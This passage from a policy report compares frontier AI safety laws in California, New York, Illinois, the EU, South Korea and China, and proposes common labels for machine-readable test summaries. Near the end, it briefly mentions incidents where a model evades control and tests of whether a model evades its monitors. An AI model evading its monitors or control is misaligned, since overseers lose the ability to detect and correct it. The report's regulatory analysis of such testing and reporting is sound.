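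One safety framework can also cover several jurisdictions. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), written for a hypothetical developer, draws mainly on the EU Code but also on SB 53. New York requires more detail than California (Kodama and Chen, *Frontier AI safety regulations*, 2026), so a developer that wants a single framework should write it to New York's standard.

A company that has not signed the Code may still use its headings. Kodama and Chen quote Commission guidelines under which a company such as Meta could explain its compliance by comparing its own measures with the Code's. The Commission also warns that companies outside the Code may receive more requests for information, because the AI Office will know less about how they comply.

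### Agreement on how to govern, disagreement on what

The CSIS report compares nine sets of rules, proposals and voluntary commitments as they stood in June 2026. These are the three state laws, the EU Code's safety chapter, pending bills in Michigan and Massachusetts, California's vetoed SB 1047, the Seoul commitments and a proposal from Anthropic.

All nine would have developers write a safety framework, publish at least part of it, assess a model's risks and reduce them. CSIS calls this convergence on how to govern a model. It finds much less agreement on what to govern: which companies have duties, how large a model must be to be covered, which risks count, and how much harm makes a risk catastrophic. The European rules cover more models, more risks and more kinds of harm than any of the state laws.

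CSIS attributes the similarities partly to the people involved. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio supported SB 1047 and then chaired a group drafting the EU Code, and Rishi Bommasani also worked on both sides of the Atlantic. The companies that lobbied over the rules were largely the same too. The agreement is therefore weaker evidence than if nine groups had reached the same answer independently, but it makes a shared format more practical.

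The agreement also mostly concerns company policies. In the CSIS comparison, "transparency" means publishing the safety framework. Two developers can publish similar frameworks and still report their tests so differently that nobody can compare the results. The rules also differ on independent evaluation. Legislators added it to SB 53 and then removed it, while Illinois kept its audits.

Some details in the CSIS report should be read with caution. It gives Illinois a typical incident deadline of 15 days, but the statute allows 72 hours. It also reports that in May 2026 the research group Epoch AI tracked only three models above the states' computing threshold (two from xAI and one from OpenAI) and about fifteen more above only the European threshold. CSIS concludes from this that the state laws would in practice cover only those two companies.

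That is probably too few. Anthropic has published a framework specifically to comply with SB 53, and Epoch has to estimate computing power for models whose developers do not disclose it. None of the states requires developers to publish that figure, so a reader who finds no transparency report for a model may be unable to tell whether the developer broke the law or the model fell below the threshold. The AI Act requires developers to document the computing power used in training, but they give that documentation to regulators.

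### When a federal rule can replace a state's

Each state law has an *equivalence provision*, which lets a developer comply with a federal standard instead of some or all of the state's own rules. None of these provisions lets a developer comply with another state's law or the EU Code instead, so even a developer's most detailed report does not exempt it from any state's rules.

California and New York limit the exemption to incident reporting. Their offices may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document if its reporting standards are substantially equivalent to the state's or stricter, and if it is meant to assess, detect or reduce catastrophic risk. A developer then declares that it will follow the federal standard, and it breaks state law if it does not. New York, unlike California, also requires a copy of each incident report at the same time as the federal authorities receive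 it.

Illinois offers a broader exemption with stricter conditions. Wilson Sonsini explains that, to qualify, a federal standard must match the state's requirements on risk assessment and independent audits as well as incidents. A developer that follows such a standard can count as complying with the whole act, to the extent that it meets the standard. The act directs the state's emergency management agency to designate at least one qualifying federal document, even if none exists.

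No federal standard appears to qualify yet:

- **The June 2026 executive order** set up voluntary reviews of models before release and does not require developers to report incidents.
- **CAISI's testing agreements** give the federal testing body access to models, but they are also voluntary and concern evaluation.
- **The federal cyber incident law of 2022** concerns attacks on critical infrastructure, whether or not AI is involved, and was not written to reduce catastrophic risk from AI models.
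- **The Great American AI Act** would come closest, because it combines incident reports to CAISI with audits twice a year, but it is still a draft. If Congress passed it with its preemption clause, developers might no longer need the states' exemptions.

California and New York could recognise a federal standard without waiting for Congress, because both accept guidance documents. CAISI could write a short standard for reporting AI incidents, and the two states could designate it. The guidance would be voluntary under federal law, but a developer that chose it would have to follow it under state law. This would be harder in Illinois, where the federal document must require audits.

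### Machine-readable summaries in Illinois

Illinois is the only state that requires machine-readable risk summaries. A machine-readable file stores each piece of information under a label, so a program can find it without interpreting a paragraph. If every developer used the same labels, a researcher could search a year's reports for every cyber test run with the safeguards off. Software could also detect that a developer had quietly changed a number after release.

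The act sets no standard labels, so Alder's developer could publish a file that gives a "cyber score" of "31/50", while the developer of a rival model, Birch, publishes a file that gives a "cyber risk" of "moderate". A program could open both files but could not compare the models. The act does not define "machine-readable" either, so a developer might argue that an ordinary web page is enough.

Officials in Illinois may have trouble fixing this. The act requires a machine-readable file without specifying its fields. It lets the emergency management agency prescribe the form of a company's registration statement, but gives the agency no express power to set the fields in a risk summary. New York does not yet require machine-readable files, but its law authorises the new office to make rules and to consider "additional reporting or publication requirements" that would promote safety and transparency,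 so the office may be able to specify fields.

### South Korea and China

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on January 22, 2026. Its safety duties apply to AI systems that were trained with at least 10^26 operations and meet further criteria for how advanced and risky they are. The compute threshold is about the same as in the American states. Korean officials indicated at the time that no existing model met all the criteria.

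A company with a covered system must identify, assess and reduce its risks, set up a way to monitor and respond to safety incidents, and submit the results to the Ministry of Science and ICT. The act applies to conduct abroad that affects the Korean market or Korean users, so it can cover American developers. Large foreign companies with no office in Korea must appoint a representative there.

Korea's safety duties have no revenue threshold. A start-up with $80 million in revenue and a large enough model could have to send the Korean ministry a report on its risk management, even though no American state would require it to summarise its risk assessments. The likely penalty is small, at most 30 million won (roughly $20,000), and the government has promised not to impose fines for at least the first year. A developer could probably reuse much of its European report for the Korean filing, but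 the ministry does not have to publish what it receives, so the filing may do little to help outsiders compare models.

China regulates according to who can use a service, regardless of how much computing power the model took to train. Its Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023, apply to companies that offer these services to the public in mainland China. Companies whose services could shape public opinion or mobilise people must complete a security assessment and file information about their algorithms with the authorities. Providers that find illegal content must stop generating it, correct the problem and report it.

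These duties apply to a small Chinese chatbot company that no American frontier law would cover, but not to a powerful model that a company uses only for its own research or to an American model not offered in China. The filings also focus on content and training data, so California could not learn from a Chinese security assessment whether a model could carry out a major cyberattack.

Since November 2025, China has also required operators of computer networks to report serious cybersecurity incidents, generally within four hours, or within one hour for critical infrastructure. An AI break-in could qualify, but the duty depends on the damage to the network, not on whether a model evaded control. A developer might have to report the same event to China within hours and to California within two weeks, for different reasons and with different facts.

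China has not yet passed a comprehensive AI law. The State Council, its cabinet, listed one in its legislative plans for 2023 and 2024, but the 2025 plan referred more generally to legislation for AI's healthy development. For now, a Chinese developer that sells a powerful model in Europe has to prepare separate documents for the two governments, with little overlap.

### A common form for incidents

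The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, published a common reporting framework for AI incidents in February 2025. Its 29 criteria, seven of them mandatory, cover matters such as the harm, the people affected and the AI system involved. The framework also covers *hazards*, events that could plausibly have led to harm, so a near miss would fit it even if no state law required anyone to report it.

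The framework is voluntary and does not replace any of the legal forms. If California used it for Alder's conveyor-belt accident, the report would give the type and severity of the harm in separate entries that officials could count. California's own short form does not provide such entries. Countries' totals would still not be comparable, because each country would keep its own rule for which events a company must report.

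Neither the G7's questionnaire nor the international network's advice on automated tests establishes a single report that developers can file in several jurisdictions. No regulator appears to treat following the network's advice as grounds for accepting a report.

### How slowly cyber reporting has come together

American companies have faced a similar problem in reporting cyberattacks for years. In 2023 the Department of Homeland Security counted 45 federal requirements to report cyber incidents, administered by 22 agencies. A bank could have to file several reports on one attack, with different definitions, deadlines and forms. The department recommended a model definition, a model timetable and a common form.

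Congress had tried to reduce the duplication in March 2022, when it passed a law on incidents affecting critical infrastructure. The law lets a company skip the new federal report if it already gives another agency substantially similar information within a similar time and the two agencies have agreed to share it. The cybersecurity agency CISA proposed detailed rules in 2024, missed the October 2025 deadline for finishing them, and moved its target to May 2026. Even on that timetable, harmonisation within one national government would have taken more than four years from statute to final rule.

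Banking regulators have had more success with the narrower aim of agreeing on how to describe an incident. In April 2025 the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally, finished a common format for reporting cyberattacks and other operational failures. Regulators can adopt the format and keep their own rules about how serious an incident must be before a bank has to report it, and when the report is due.

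That approach is promising for AI. Reconciling Europe's definition of a serious incident with California's would take years, because the two reflect different views of which harms the law should address. Agreeing on one way to identify the model version in every report should be easier. There are also far fewer frontier developers than banks, and the three states already use mostly the same wording.

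### The smallest useful change

The simplest way to make filings comparable would be to agree on the labels in Illinois's machine-readable summaries. Large developers already have to produce these files. For each test that a developer relies on when it decides to release a model, the file would give:

- the model version and the date of the test;
- the risk it measures, under one of the headings that the states and the EU share;
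- which safeguards were on, and the tools, time and attempts allowed;
- the number of tasks, the score and its uncertainty;
- who ran the test and who paid for it.

Even with common labels, Alder's 31 out of 50 and Birch's 38 out of 50 would come from different exercises. But a reader would see at once that Birch had ten attempts at each exercise and Alder had one. The developer would republish the file with a new version number whenever it changed an entry.

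No legislature would need to act first. Illinois's agency could publish the labels as a recommendation, and New York's office could try to require them under its rulemaking power. California would accept the same file as part of a transparency report, and the developer could attach it to the full report it sends to the AI Office. If New York's rule survived, any large developer covered by its law would have to complete the file and would have little reason to prepare a different one for Illinois.

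The legal powers are uncertain, though. Under New York's law, the office "may consider" additional requirements, and a developer could argue that this does not let it impose them. State AI laws are also at risk because a December 2025 executive order created a federal task force to challenge them in court. As of July 2026, Wilson Sonsini knew of no federal challenge to the California or New York laws but thought Illinois's was more exposed because it requires audits. State officials may hesitate to develop a standard that Congress or a court could soon set aside.

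Developers may also object to the line about tools and attempts, because details of elicitation could help attackers or competitors. The file could leave out the prompts and give only the number of attempts and the general type of tool. That would be enough to warn readers when two scores shouldn't be compared.

Nobody has yet agreed on suitable labels for all the shared risks. The STREAM standard covers chemical and biological tests, and its criteria would need changes for an hours-long hacking exercise or a test of whether a model evades its monitors. The Illinois act takes effect on January 1, 2027. If each developer designs its own file before officials recommend one, all of them will have to rebuild files that already comply with the law in order to adopt a common format.
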